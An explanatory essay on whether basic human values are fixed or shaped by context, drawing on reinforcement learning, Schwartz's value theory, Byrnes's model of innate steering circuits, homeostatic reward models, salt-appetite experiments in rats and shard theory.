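# Are Basic Human Values Fixed, or Shaped by Context?

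## What it would mean for a value to stay fixed

In the broadest sense, a value is anything that guides a person's choices, such as wanting to be safe, enjoying the company of friends, caring about honesty or avoiding pain. Much of what people want varies with their circumstances, such as how hungry they are or what stage of life they are in. But some wants seem impossible to change. For example, it is hard to see how anyone could decide to want their own misery.

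A value could stay fixed in the way that a game-playing program's goal does. AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. Training changed nearly everything about how the program played, but it never changed what counted as a win. If the wish not to suffer stays constant in the same way, at least one human value is fixed.

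Shard theory, an account of human values by the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, seems to leave no room for a fixed value. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, describes values as influences on decisions that past rewards have formed and particular contexts activate. *Rock bottom terminal value*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, concludes after some discussion of shard theory that "no particular value is static" and that only valuing itself is permanent.

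### Where the reward comes from

AlphaZero uses reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from a score. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) describes the usual set-up. An agent acts, its environment changes, and a part of that environment called the critic returns a number, the reward signal. The reward function is the rule that turns states of the environment into these numbers. The agent gradually adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over the long run, which can mean giving up some reward now.

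For AlphaZero, the number depends on who won. Training alters the weights, the numbers inside the program's neural network, which come to encode which positions are promising. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), the same design learned all three games, but a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. The network had to learn to recognize a good position, while the programmers supplied the rule that winning scores well.

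In one sense, people, like AlphaZero, have a reward function outside the part that learns, even though it is inside the skull. Barto warns against picturing the agent as a whole animal. The agent is only the component that learns from reward, and the critic is part of the animal's own nervous system. So it is about half right to answer the puzzle by saying that AlphaZero's standard of success lies outside its learned weights, while our values lie within us, where learning can change them.

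A more important difference is what the two reward functions respond to. AlphaZero's depends only on the result of the game. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines reward for living things by how far an event brings the body back towards its best internal state, so a glass of water is worth much more to a thirsty person than to someone who has just drunk two. It seems more useful to describe this as a constant rule that takes the state of the body as an input than as a reward function that keeps changing, because that leaves open whether the rule itself ever changes (at puberty, for instance).

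In people, reward is the brain signal that strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to it, and the innate reward function is the genetically built rule that turns bodily and sensory states into reward. Credit assignment is the process that determines which of the many preceding thoughts and actions are strengthened. In CHAI's example, a friend smiles, the smile triggers reward, and the thoughts that came before it, such as the idea of telling a joke, gain influence on later decisions. The world model is the brain's learned picture of what exists and what leads to what, which lets a person judge a plan by imagining how it would turn out.

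The reward function is still not a value in the sense of an aim. Steven Byrnes (2023) stresses in *Valence & Normativity* that innate drives are not goals. A goal such as getting out of debt is made of concepts that a person has to learn during their lifetime. An innate drive is a circuit that produces a certain signal under certain conditions, and it contains no concept of debt or even of pain. Someone who says they cannot want their own misery might therefore be describing either a circuit that always responds to injury in the same way or a learned aim that has never been overturned. The comparison with AlphaZero supports only the claim about the circuit. A person whose pain circuit never changes could still learn to seek out a particular painful thing.

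### Ends and means

Some changes in what people want can be explained without any change in what they ultimately care about. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), someone who wants chocolate pockets their car keys so they can drive to the supermarket and buy some. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate in the shop, so they take the keys back out of their pocket and order a chocolate pizza instead.

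Wanting the keys was an instrumental value, one held because it serves another value. Wanting the chocolate was, at least within the story, a ground-level value: one held for its own sake and not derived from any other. (Yudkowsky and many others call these terminal values.)

The distinction has a simple mathematical form. Let $U(o)$ be how good an outcome $o$ is and $P(o \mid a)$ the probability of that outcome if the person takes action $a$. The expected utility of the action is

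$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

and an ideal decision-maker picks the action for which this is highest. Yudkowsky imagines a man whose sister has pneumonia. Her survival has utility 1 and her death 0. He thinks she has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it, so the two expected utilities are 0.9 and 0.3, and he gives her the drug. Now swap the probabilities: he comes to believe that penicillin is what is making her ill. He will fight to keep it away from her. His behaviour has reversed and $U$ has not moved at all. Ground-level values sit in $U$, while instrumental ones depend on $P$ as well and shift whenever beliefs about the world shift.

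People don't keep $U$ and $P$ separate. As Yudkowsky points out, "we should ban guns" and "we should save lives" feel like the same sort of conviction, though the first probably gets its force from something else, and people don't fully remember how they came to hold their values. Asking someone whether they want a thing for its own sake is therefore a weak test. Even the person who wants chocolate may want it for the taste, and the taste for the pleasure.

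*Rock bottom terminal value* follows that chain to its end. It argues that even life and consciousness are instrumental, because nobody would want them if existence were nothing but pain, and that the only final value is happiness or flourishing. On this view, a mother who dies to save her son does so because she judges that the world will flourish more if he lives, even though she won't be there to enjoy it. But if "more flourishing" covers whatever outcome the agent judges better, hardly any choice could count as evidence against the theory, and a description that loose would make almost any value look fixed.

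### Fixed with respect to what?

A value is invariant if it stays unchanged when some stated thing changes. The stated thing matters, and people who argue about fixed values often leave it out. Write $w(p, t, s)$ for the weight that person $p$, at age $t$ and in situation $s$, gives to some value. There are at least four claims one might be making:

- Across situations: for one person at one age, $w$ is the same whatever the situation.
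- Across a life: for one person in comparable situations, $w$ is the same at every age.
- Across persons: any two people of the same age and in the same situation have the same $w$.
- Across cultures: the average $w$ is the same in every culture, comparing like with like.

If a value does not vary across persons, it does not vary across cultures either, since a culture's average comes from its members. The reverse does not hold, because two countries can have the same average even if their members hold very different values. Apart from this implication, the claims are independent of one another.

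Security makes a good test case. Shalom Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, defines it as the safety, harmony and stability of society, of relationships and of the self. Schwartz is a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem who has surveyed values around the world, and security is one of ten basic values that, on his theory, people in all cultures recognise. He also says that a value may be very important to one person and unimportant to another. So security can be present in every culture while its weight differs from neighbour to neighbour. (Recognition everywhere is also a weaker claim than equal average weight everywhere.)

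Age provides another case in which some of these claims can hold while others fail. Schwartz expects security to matter more as people get older, because failing strength and memory make a predictable environment more important. If everyone followed exactly the same upward curve, security would be invariant across persons but would still change over every life. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart, whose work Schwartz reports, argues instead that people form their values in adolescence and change little afterwards, so those who grew up amid poverty or danger keep a high regard for material security even as their country grows rich. The value is then stable within each life but differs between generations. Both accounts predict that older people in a survey taken today will rank security higher than younger people do, so a survey at one date cannot show which is true.

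Circumstances also affect how much weight people give their values. Schwartz writes that people tend to give more importance to values they can easily act on and less to those they are blocked from pursuing. Workers whose jobs give them freedom of choice, for example, come to care more about directing their own lives. Security follows the opposite pattern, becoming more important under economic hardship and social upheaval and less important in comfort. The weight people give security therefore seems to vary, at least with circumstances that last months or years, but the tendency to care more about it when it is threatened might itself be common to everyone and constant through life, much as the rule behind thirst can stay constant while thirst comes and goes. The claim that security is a fixed human value could mean that everyone has it, that everyone gives it the same weight, or that its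 weight responds to threat in the same way in everyone. Schwartz's material supports the first fairly directly, contradicts the second, and offers less evidence on the third.

### Where the environment enters

Surroundings can influence behaviour at three points. They can affect which values a person comes to have (formation), whether a value the person already has influences a particular choice (activation), and what means the person chooses to act on that value.

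A woman who lived through a currency collapse as a teenager might form a strong attachment to financial safety. For most of the year this value has no visible effect. Then a rumour of redundancies goes round her office and activates the value she already held, so she decides against a holiday. Whether she goes on to hoard cash, buy gold or retrain as a nurse depends on what she believes will keep her safe. If a colleague persuades her that gold is a bad bet, she will give up on gold but still value financial safety. An observer would see her behaviour change each time, but could not tell from the change alone whether the environment had formed a value, activated one, or changed her beliefs about how to pursue it.

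Experiments can sometimes distinguish the activation of something already learned from the formation of something new. Barto recounts one from 1971, in which the psychologist Mollenauer trained rats to run down an alley for food. Rats trained while hungry ran faster than rats trained while well fed. The hungry rats might simply have learned a habit of running fast, so Mollenauer trained another group hungry and tested it full. These rats slowed down immediately, without first having to learn that food is less rewarding on a full stomach. The change in bodily state had acted directly on what they already knew, so this was activation without new formation. Human cases are rarely this clear, because a change of situation usually also brings new experiences and beliefs.

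The three points of entry bear differently on whether values are fixed. Differences in means are compatible with every version of the claim that they are. For example, one village may store grain and another may marry its children into distant families, both to protect against famine. Differences in formation directly challenge the claim that values are the same across people and cultures. Activation is the contested case, because whether an inactive value has disappeared or is only dormant depends on what one takes a value to be.

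### One word, several meanings

Schwartz, Pope and Turner, and Byrnes use the word "value" differently. Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that transcend particular actions and situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Pope and Turner, as CHAI summarises them, treat a value as a contextual influence on decision-making. Byrnes prefers the usage he thinks is closest to everyday speech, in which someone's values are whatever they say when asked what they value. Values of this kind tend to sound nice and may have very little effect on what the person does. He calls the things that do move people "desires", a term that would cover most of what Pope and Turner call values.

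Byrnes discusses a smoker who wants to quit. In Pope and Turner's sense, the pull towards a cigarette after dinner is a value, and so is the resolve to quit, provided it ever affects a decision. In Byrnes's sense, the smoker values quitting but only desires the cigarette. In Schwartz's sense, neither is quite a value, because both concern one specific activity. The values would be the broader goals behind them, such as pleasure for smoking and personal safety for quitting.

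Much of the dispute disappears once the terms are defined. A craving that goes away when the smoker leaves the bar is not a counterexample to Schwartz, because it doesn't meet his definition of a value. Finding that someone ranks kindness first on a questionnaire every year for twenty years doesn't refute shard theory either, since many separate contextual influences could all favour kindness. Schwartz says that people adapt their values to their circumstances, so he is not claiming that values are immune to experience. When he calls them trans-situational, he means that the same goal applies at work, at home and in the voting booth, which leaves open how the person acquired the goal and whether it will last.

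Other disagreements remain however the terms are defined. One is whether the broad goals people profess have much effect on what they do. Byrnes thinks it entirely normal for a person who values being a good friend to be a bad one; the value then shows mainly in guilt, excuses or reluctance to think about the matter. If that is common, people could give stable answers to a questionnaire while their conduct varied widely. Another disagreement is whether there is any influence on choice that no experience can remove and no context can suppress. The wish not to suffer is the obvious candidate.

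There is also disagreement about how much people share at the start. Byrnes argues that almost everyone has the same kinds of innate drives, but that their relative strengths differ a good deal. Some people feel the drive to be liked strongly and others only mildly, and the same is true of compassion and revenge. He suspects that people who reflected carefully on what they want would therefore end up wanting different things. Someone who expects reflection to bring everyone to the same ground-level values has to show either that these differences are small or that reflection would cancel them out.

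## What is innate: reward circuits and bodily needs

The circuitry that produces reward is the part of human motivation most likely to be fixed. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* (last revised in January 2026), Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch and a part that doesn't. The learning part makes up more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum. Early in life it produces random, useless outputs, and experience then adjusts its billions or trillions of connections until the outputs help the animal. Byrnes calls the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the steering part. It runs on rules that the genome supplies, including the innate reward function.

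Byrnes likens these rules to the dull, specific code in tax software that adds a certain form to every Texas return. One rule produces goosebumps in the cold. Another responds to undernourishment by creating hunger, rewarding the cortex for getting food, slowing growth and reducing sensitivity to pain. The steering part can also act alone. Mice would probably die before learning to flee birds by trial and error, but they appear to have a brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark blob overhead, usually a bird, and connects directly to a circuit for running away.

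Otherwise the steering part works by sending training signals to the learning part, above all reward. This is how Byrnes explains why squirrels and people turn out so differently although their cortices learn in roughly similar ways. A squirrel's brainstem might send reward for burying nuts, and a person's for gaining social status. (He admits that this is oversimplified.)

Each part needs its own access to the senses. The visual cortex learns patterns from what the animal sees, so it isn't fixed in advance which of its neurons, if any, will respond to an expanding dark blob. An inherited escape circuit therefore can't take its input from the visual cortex, but it can take it from the superior colliculus, a separate visual area in the brainstem with innate detectors.

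Byrnes includes hunger, pain, disgust, fear of heights and spiders, curiosity, awe and a sense of beauty among the drives in the steering part, along with the social instincts that underlie love, guilt, loyalty and the sense of justice. He argues for including these because reasons have to stop somewhere. If someone says you ought to put pebbles in your ears, and the only reason they give is that your ears have no pebbles in them, you will keep asking why until the answer appeals to something you already care about. High-functioning sociopaths, a couple of whom Byrnes has known well, can answer questions about honour and fairness correctly without feeling moved by either. This is decent evidence that understanding a norm is separate from caring about it, but weaker evidence that sociopaths lack an innate circuit, since their upbringing might also have been different.

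Byrnes goes further and claims that all motivation ultimately comes from the steering part. An essay on his work in the magazine Asterisk cites in support a 2023 study of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found a disproportionate number of the brain's distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if these regions hold many specific inherited rules while the cortex holds a general learning machine, though a count of cell types can't show what the rules are.

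### Why the genome can't point at a concept

Turner argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that there can't be a gene for justice or for fear of death, even though the drives on Byrnes's list have familiar names like these. He starts from a problem in AI. Suppose engineers want a system to value trees. They expect it to form a concept of a tree during training, but they can't write a rule in advance that rewards the system whenever that concept is active, because they don't know where in the network the concept will be or how the network will encode it.

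The same problem applies to the fear of death. Children have to learn what death is, and the neurons that come to represent it will differ from one child to the next. A hardwired circuit has to connect to neurons at predictable places, so the genome can't contain a circuit that fires when, and only when, a person is thinking about death, and then makes them afraid. Turner draws the same conclusion about thoughts of one's family, of cheating on a partner, of being scammed and of someone else's higher status. Cells in the retina do sit at predictable places, so an inherited circuit could use their signals to detect something like a cute face and trigger reward.

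Turner uses people who are blind from birth to argue against an innate circuit that locates the concept of a person by its position in the brain. Such a circuit might work in sighted people, because brains develop along similar lines. Neurons that detect edges end up in much the same area in everyone, shape detectors form near them, and perhaps the concept of a person settles at a reliable distance from both. But the brains of people blind from birth organise themselves very differently, so the circuit would miss the concept, and they would lose whatever concern for others it was supposed to provide. If blind people care about others just as sighted people do, the circuit is not what makes anyone care.

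The blind case is strong evidence against a fixed address, but weaker evidence against an inherited circuit that finds the neurons for a concept by what they respond to. For example, the genome might encode a crude template of a tree, and the circuit might attach to whichever neurons respond most strongly when something matches the template. Turner thinks mechanisms of this kind are possible but unlikely. He first put the chance that evolution had produced a circuit for detecting thoughts about other people at less than 4%. After a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he put the chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events at about 8%, and later lowered it to 3%.

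### Fears, attraction and disgust

People do seem to inherit an interest in some specific things. Almost everyone becomes sexually attracted to other people, many fear snakes, and the smell of rotting meat disgusts nearly anyone. One reply to Turner's essay cites these cases as proof that evolution solved the problem through "proxy matching", in which an innate detector responds to a simple cue that usually accompanies the right target, and learning fills in the rest.

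Imprinting in chicks is the clearest case. A newly hatched chick has a circuit that responds to roughly any large, persistent, moving thing nearby. That is almost always a parent, and the chick learns to recognise and follow that individual. If a human or a glider is there instead during the critical period, the chick follows that. The reply explains attraction similarly, with innate detectors for faces, symmetry and body shape that guide later learning. Its evidence is that attraction misfires as a crude detector would, for instance by responding to pictures.

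Turner accepts that all this happens but denies that it answers his argument. The senses detect a large moving object directly, so the genome can specify a response to it without referring to a learned concept. Another comment under his essay suggests an even simpler explanation for the fear of snakes and spiders, which is that people may inherit a tendency to pay attention to those shapes and so have more chances to learn to fear them.

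Disgust shows how the innate and learned parts might fit together. Byrnes separates the disgust reaction, a set of facial movements and feelings, from the concept of disgust and the things that trigger the reaction. He thinks the reaction and a few taste and smell triggers are innate. The concept is learned and differs between cultures. Most triggers are also learned, so a person can be disgusted by drinking from a stranger's toothbrush glass without having inherited that dislike.

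Byrnes proposes that circuits he calls Thought Assessors connect learned ideas to innate reactions. Each one belongs to the learning part and learns to predict one response of the steering part. Suppose a dog barks loudly beside a small child and the brainstem produces a startle. An assessor with input from many cortical neurons learns to predict the startle. Connections from neurons that were active for the dog, and for the gate it stood behind, survive because they help with the prediction, while others weaken. Weeks later, the mere thought of walking past the gate frightens the child. The brainstem contributed only the startle and has no representation of dogs or gates. The Asterisk essay describes the theory as far from validated in its details, but finds a suggestive parallel in fruit flies, which have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron feeding separate compartments of a learning centre.

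One critic makes a more basic objection to Turner, that evolution never had to locate concepts in the cortex. Animals regulated their bodies and avoided danger long before they had a cortex. The critic argues that newer brain areas learn partly by predicting signals from the older systems that handle these tasks, so learned ideas are connected to them from the start. For example, imagining a dangerous-looking person with a weapon is enough to set off the older systems' chemical fear response. Turner agrees that his essay should have discussed this and expects some of it to be true, but he asks for evidence that the connection reliably extends to abstract concepts.

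Some of this disagreement is about whether an indirect route counts as access. Either way, an inherited detector combined with learning can give nearly everyone the same value, even though that value still depends on the environment. Chicks follow their mothers because their mothers are normally present. A human value that develops in the same way could appear in every known culture and still not develop in a child whose early surroundings were unusual enough.

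### Reward as the easing of a bodily need

Bodily needs are the innate drives that theorists can describe most exactly. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, treat the state of the body as a point $H$ in a space with one dimension for each thing the body regulates, such as temperature or glucose. Each quantity $h_i$ has a set point $h_i^*$, its ideal level. The drive $D$ is a measure of how far the body is from all its set points:

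$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m}$$

Here $n$ and $m$ are constants that determine how quickly drive grows as the body moves away from its ideal state. If an outcome changes the body by an amount $K$, its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

$$r(H, K) = D(H) - D(H + K)$$

Take a single nutrient with a set point of 10, and let $D$ be the squared distance from it. The same 2 units of the nutrient are then worth very different amounts:

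| Level before | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 16 | +20 |
| 7 | 9 | 1 | +8 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The function is the same in every row, and only the state of the body differs.

Squared distance is a simplification. To match how animals behave, Keramati and Gutkin need $n > m > 1$, partly because a strong need makes other rewards less attractive. A very thirsty animal, for example, has little interest in dry food, and the formula reproduces this. With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, if an animal is 2 units short of food and has no other need, a meal that makes up the shortage reduces its drive by 4. If the animal is also 3 units short of water, the same meal reduces its drive by only 0.85, from about 9.85 to 9.

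Keramati and Gutkin also prove that pursuing this kind of reward amounts to keeping the body stable, provided that the animal discounts the future, giving less weight to later rewards. Without discounting, the successive rewards simply add up to the difference between the starting drive and the final drive:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t = D(H_0) - D(H_T)$$

Without discounting, an animal that nearly starved and then recovered would receive the same total reward as one that ate steadily and ended in the same condition. Discounting favours reducing drive early and staying near the set point.

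Learning can help keep the body at its set point before any need arises. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, and the same distinctive cue came before each injection. Their temperature dropped markedly on the first day, but over eight days the drop disappeared because the cue had begun to trigger a warming response. On the ninth day, the cue came without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. The learned response served a temperature target that the animals already had.

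### The salt experiments

Salt is a good test of this theory because the body can easily have too much or too little of it. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* shows the reversal in rats' dopamine neurons, cells closely involved in reward learning. When rats with enough sodium tasted a salty solution, they licked less and these neurons fired below their normal rate. After the experimenters depleted the rats of sodium, the rats licked the same solution vigorously and the neurons fired in even larger bursts than they did for sugar.

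A rat that is short of sodium can find out that salt is now pleasant as soon as it tastes some. *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (Byrnes, 2020) discusses at length a more surprising experiment, in which the rats had no chance to taste salt first. A metal lever slid briefly into the rats' cage, and each time an apparatus squirted water as salty as the Dead Sea into their mouths. The rats found it repulsive and learned to keep away from the lever. The experimenters then depleted them of sodium, a condition the rats had never been in before, and presented the lever again. This time the rats went straight to it and nibbled it. They had not yet tasted salt in their new state, so they could not have learned from experience that it was now worth having.

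This is hard to explain if the brain stores a single value for each cue and changes it only through further experience. The stored value of the lever was negative, so the rats should have kept avoiding it until they had tasted the salt again. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, instead combine the learned value $V$ with a positive factor $\kappa$ that depends on the current state of the body. Where a need only makes a good thing more or less attractive, they multiply $V$ by $\kappa$. That can't turn a negative value positive, so for salt they add the logarithm of $\kappa$:

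$$V_{\text{now}} = V + \log \kappa$$

In their illustration, a cue for intense salt reaches a learned value of about −1.25 after ten steps. Any $\kappa$ above about 3.5 makes the cue's current value positive without changing its learned value. The change also has to apply to the salt cue but not to every other unpleasant cue. A value of −1.25 alone would not distinguish a lever that predicts salt from one that predicts something bitter. So the rats must have stored something about the taste itself, and their brains must have recalculated that taste's value when the lever reappeared.

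Three experiments in *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats* found that rats' preference for a place depended on whether they were sodium-deprived. Rats drank salt solution in one compartment and water in another on alternate days, then chose between the compartments when neither contained anything to drink. Sodium-deprived rats preferred the compartment where they had drunk salt solution, while normal rats preferred the one where they had drunk water. When the experimenters switched which group was sodium-deprived, the preferences switched too.

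One experiment fits this picture less well. Cone and colleagues trained rats to associate a cue with salt and recorded their dopamine responses. Rats that had learned about the cue while short of sodium responded to it when they were short of sodium again, but not when they had enough. Rats that had learned while they had enough sodium did not respond to the cue even when they later needed salt. Like untrained rats, they responded only to the salt itself. In *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia*, van Swieten and Bogacz (2020) explain this with a model in which the speed of learning is proportional to the square of the need, so a rat with a need of 2 learns 100 times as fast as one with a need of 0.2.

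From that model alone, we would expect rats that had encountered the lever while they had plenty of sodium to show little interest in it. Perhaps Dead Sea water was so unpleasant that the rats learned a good deal from it anyway. Dopamine release and approach are also different measures, so the two results may conflict less directly than they appear to.

Stored values clearly matter in some cases. Van Swieten and Bogacz mention animals that still prefer actions they learned while hungry even when they are full. In the experiments Byrnes discusses in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), rats had to experience an outcome in a new bodily state before they acted as if its value had changed. Brains probably use both stored values and immediate recalculation, and salt is probably a favourable case for recalculation because rats have an inherited sodium detector on the tongue.

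That detector is itself fairly crude. Sodium-deprived rats with no previous experience can't tell sodium chloride from lithium chloride, and they drink both, although lithium does nothing to restore their sodium. They do distinguish potassium. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, therefore base reward on the benefit that a taste predicts, because the actual benefit comes too late to guide the next lick. The prediction $\hat{K}$ starts at an innate level and moves towards the real effect $K$ with each experience:

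$$\hat{K} \leftarrow \hat{K} + \epsilon\,(K - \hat{K})$$

If $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and the predicted benefit of a useless salt starts at 2, it falls to 1.8 after one drink and to about 0.7 after ten. The innate part of salt appetite is thus a response to a taste that has usually indicated sodium, and experience can correct that response.

This also affects how to describe what the rats inherited. Byrnes originally wrote that the genome was "trying" to install the goal of eating salt when salt is short, and had succeeded. Yudkowsky objected that natural selection had favoured only reproductive success, a concept no rat has. In his view, rats have complicated machinery that makes certain imagined states attractive, and it looks like one simple goal to people because they have similar machinery. Byrnes answered that "trying" was a metaphor comparing the genes to a programmer who writes the steering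 part. He also came to think that he had read too much into the nibbling. The lever had never delivered salt in response to anything the rats did. It may simply have been what they were attending to when their brainstems signalled that something very good was coming.

### How far the innate part is fixed

The formula covers only part of what Byrnes calls innate. Curiosity and awe don't obviously restore any bodily quantity to its ideal level. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, reports that psychologists have largely stopped explaining motivation as the reduction of unpleasant drives and now emphasise the pull of attractive things. Even salt doesn't fit the formula neatly. Sodium-deprived rats like very salty water, but they like moderately salty water more, even though it supplies less sodium per mouthful. But some social needs may work rather like hunger.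 The Asterisk essay cites research from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard on a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus through which isolation becomes unpleasant. The mice then seek more contact when they are reunited.

Set points can also move. A fever raises the temperature the body defends, so a person with a temperature of 38 degrees may shiver and ask for a blanket. In the numerical example, moving the set point from 10 to 12 changes the worth of 2 units at level 10 from −4 to +4. Experience can have similar but longer-lasting effects. Animals that have repeatedly run short of salt may later eat more of it than they need. Byrnes attributes such cases to inherited adjustment rules, roughly "if salt has often been scarce, err on the side of eating extra", and thinks the hypothalamus probably contains many of them. If so, the rule is constant and a person's history is one of its inputs.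 That description is reasonable, but it weakens the claim of fixity, because two people with the same rule could differ for life in how strongly they want something.

Puberty is a more serious exception. Byrnes holds that the innate reward function itself changes between stages of life, through development rather than learning, and his example is the rise in sex drive. Experiments on male hamsters support this, since sexual stimuli that are not rewarding to juveniles become rewarding as they mature, even without prior experience of them. Shard theory's defenders largely agree with Byrnes here. A reply from Turner's side attributes sexual desires that appear later in life mostly to timed changes in the reward circuitry.

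A reward function that follows an inherited timetable changes over a lifetime, since a child of six and an adult of twenty get reward from different things. One could again describe this as a single fixed rule with age or hormone levels among its inputs, but with enough inputs, any change would fit a fixed rule. The reward function could still be the same across people if everyone had the same timetable. Byrnes doesn't think they quite do, because he expects people to inherit drives of different strengths, a view he finds twin studies support. The best candidates for something fixed in everyone are therefore narrow: certain tastes, certain kinds of bodily shortage, and the response to injury.

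## How experience builds values: shard theory

Inherited reward circuits might explain why a baby likes sugar, but not why an adult keeps a promise. In shard theory, Pope and Turner try to explain how people develop adult values from a few crude rewards, almost entirely through learning.

Pope and Turner make three assumptions about the brain. The first, taken from Byrnes, is that the cortex learns from scratch, meaning that genes set its overall layout but its fine wiring is largely random at first. The second is that the cortex constantly predicts what the person will sense and think next, and corrects itself against what happens. This is called self-supervised learning because events, rather than a teacher, supply the right answers, and Pope and Turner think it produces the world model. The third is that the brain does reinforcement learning, with inherited circuits supplying the reward,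 though they leave open exactly which learning rule it uses.

The assumption about random wiring is only approximate. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope said that genes give the cortex some structure at birth, but very little information about behaviour. He also allowed for inherited reflexes, such as pulling a hand away from pain, and habits of attention. For example, babies probably look at faces more than at other things, so they learn more about faces. This affects what they come to value, even if nothing rewards them for looking.

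A shard is a set of learned influences on choice that grew from similar past rewards and is active in similar contexts. In CHAI's example of the smiling friend, the strengthened thoughts become part of a friendship shard. Pope and Turner use "context" to mean whatever signals reach the relevant circuits in the brain, so two people at the same table can be in very different contexts if one is hungry or thinking about a funeral.

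### From a sip of juice to a plan

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby with a pouch of apple juice. They suppose that genes build a circuit that produces reward when the baby's tongue detects sugar and its body needs food. They call the story speculative, but it makes the proposed mechanism fairly clear.

The baby happens to grab the pouch and take a sip. The sugar circuit fires, and the reward strengthens whatever in her brain had just produced the grab. After some repetitions, she has a reflex to move an arm towards a pouch in the middle of her view. She can't yet try to get juice that is out of sight.

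As her world model develops, it starts to include things she can't currently see, such as a pouch behind her. One day she turns round, sees the pouch, and grabs it by the old reflex. The reward now strengthens the turn as well as the grab, so she becomes more likely to turn when her world model places juice behind her. In this way, a response to a visual pattern gradually becomes attached to the concept of juice.

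Learning to predict her sensations also lets the baby plan. It has taught her what her movements usually lead to, so she can now choose a movement because she expects it to bring the pouch into view. This gets her juice more often, so reward strengthens the habit of planning too.

Meanwhile other shards have been growing, perhaps around friendly adults. A baby who kept turning from the juice to her father and back again would reach neither, and Pope and Turner expect learning to discourage such dithering. They call the process of settling on one plan bidding. When the juice shard is active, it raises the probability of plans that the world model predicts will end in juice, and other shards do the same for other plans. The word is a metaphor, since they think most shards resemble agents about as much as a thermostat does, and they doubt that shards have their own world models.

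The lamprey, a jawless fish, seems to choose between actions in a similar way. Different regions of its pallium, the structure that evolved into the cortex in other animals, specialise in different behaviours, such as tracking prey or fleeing a predator. Each region sends a signal to the striatum, deeper in the brain, and its strength depends on the fish's surroundings and internal state. The striatum lets the strongest signal through and blocks the rest. This is decent evidence that brains can settle conflicts by something like bidding, but it is only weak evidence about whether reward created the options.

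Shards might also consist largely of memories. The neuroscientists Shadlen and Shohamy propose that a person choosing between an apple and a chocolate bar recalls memories of each, such as their grandmother's apple pie or how they felt after eating chocolate. The memories come to mind one at a time because only a few pathways lead from the memory networks to the neurons that weigh the evidence. If choices work this way, the memory that juice tastes sweet is both part of a person's world model and a reason to drink juice. A person's values would then vary with the memories and feelings that a situation brings back, and people in a low mood do find it easier to remember bad things.

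### Why the shard aims at juice

Pope and Turner think the baby usually won't learn to value reward itself, even though all her successful actions led to it. In their view, reward shapes values by strengthening only the thoughts that helped produce it. Pope described it on AXRP as "the chisel that shapes those values". When the baby turned round, she was thinking something like "the juice is behind me", so that thought grew stronger. The thought "this will set off my sugar circuit" wasn't strengthened, because she had no such concept and it played no part in her turning.

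Suppose the baby has grown up and someone offers her a wire that would stimulate her sugar circuit directly. Her world model correctly predicts that the wire would produce a lot of reward. It also predicts that she would drink less juice, so the juice shard counts against the plan. Pope and Turner apply the same reasoning to a pill that would make someone 10% more comfortable with murder. The person judges the pill by their current values, which count against a future with more murder.

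This argument depends on the order in which people learn things. A child learns about juice years before learning about reward circuits, and by then the juice shard is well established. Pope and Turner accept that some people also form shards around pleasant experiences for their own sake, but suspect that even committed hedonists care about other things.

In experiments, rats with electrodes in the brain's reward pathways pressed a lever for stimulation until exhausted, ignoring food and water even when starving. This doesn't contradict shard theory, because the rats had already felt the stimulation, and each burst would have strengthened whatever made them press the lever. The theory predicts that people will refuse a wire they have only heard about, but not that they could easily give one up after trying it. Addictive drugs suggest that they often couldn't.

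A later LessWrong discussion, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain of thought*, includes a different objection. Some people do seem to pursue reward, for example by looking for fun and excitement, and a more intelligent learner might form an accurate concept of reward and make that its aim. This is possible, but researchers who study reward circuits presumably have the concept already, and they don't seem to seek electrical stimulation of their own reward circuits.

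### Three cases of context

The philosopher Peter Singer imagines someone who could save a drowning child at the cost of a pair of shoes. Most people would probably do it, yet few give the same amount of money to save a child far away. Pope and Turner attribute the difference to the situations in which people learned to care about children. Suppose people inherit a circuit that responds to smiles. They mostly saw children smile after comforting or helping them face to face, so seeing a child in trouble activates the resulting shard much more strongly than knowing about one. Pope and Turner think this also helps explain why people asked to protect a hundred times as many children don't offer close to a hundred times as much money.

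Pope and Turner see no need for a special adaptation that favours people nearby, but such an adaptation would produce the same behaviour. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing people with different histories. If Pope and Turner are right, someone who has spent very little time around children should feel a weaker urge to rescue a drowning child. One reader doubts this, since an adult who simply understands what is happening would surely jump in.

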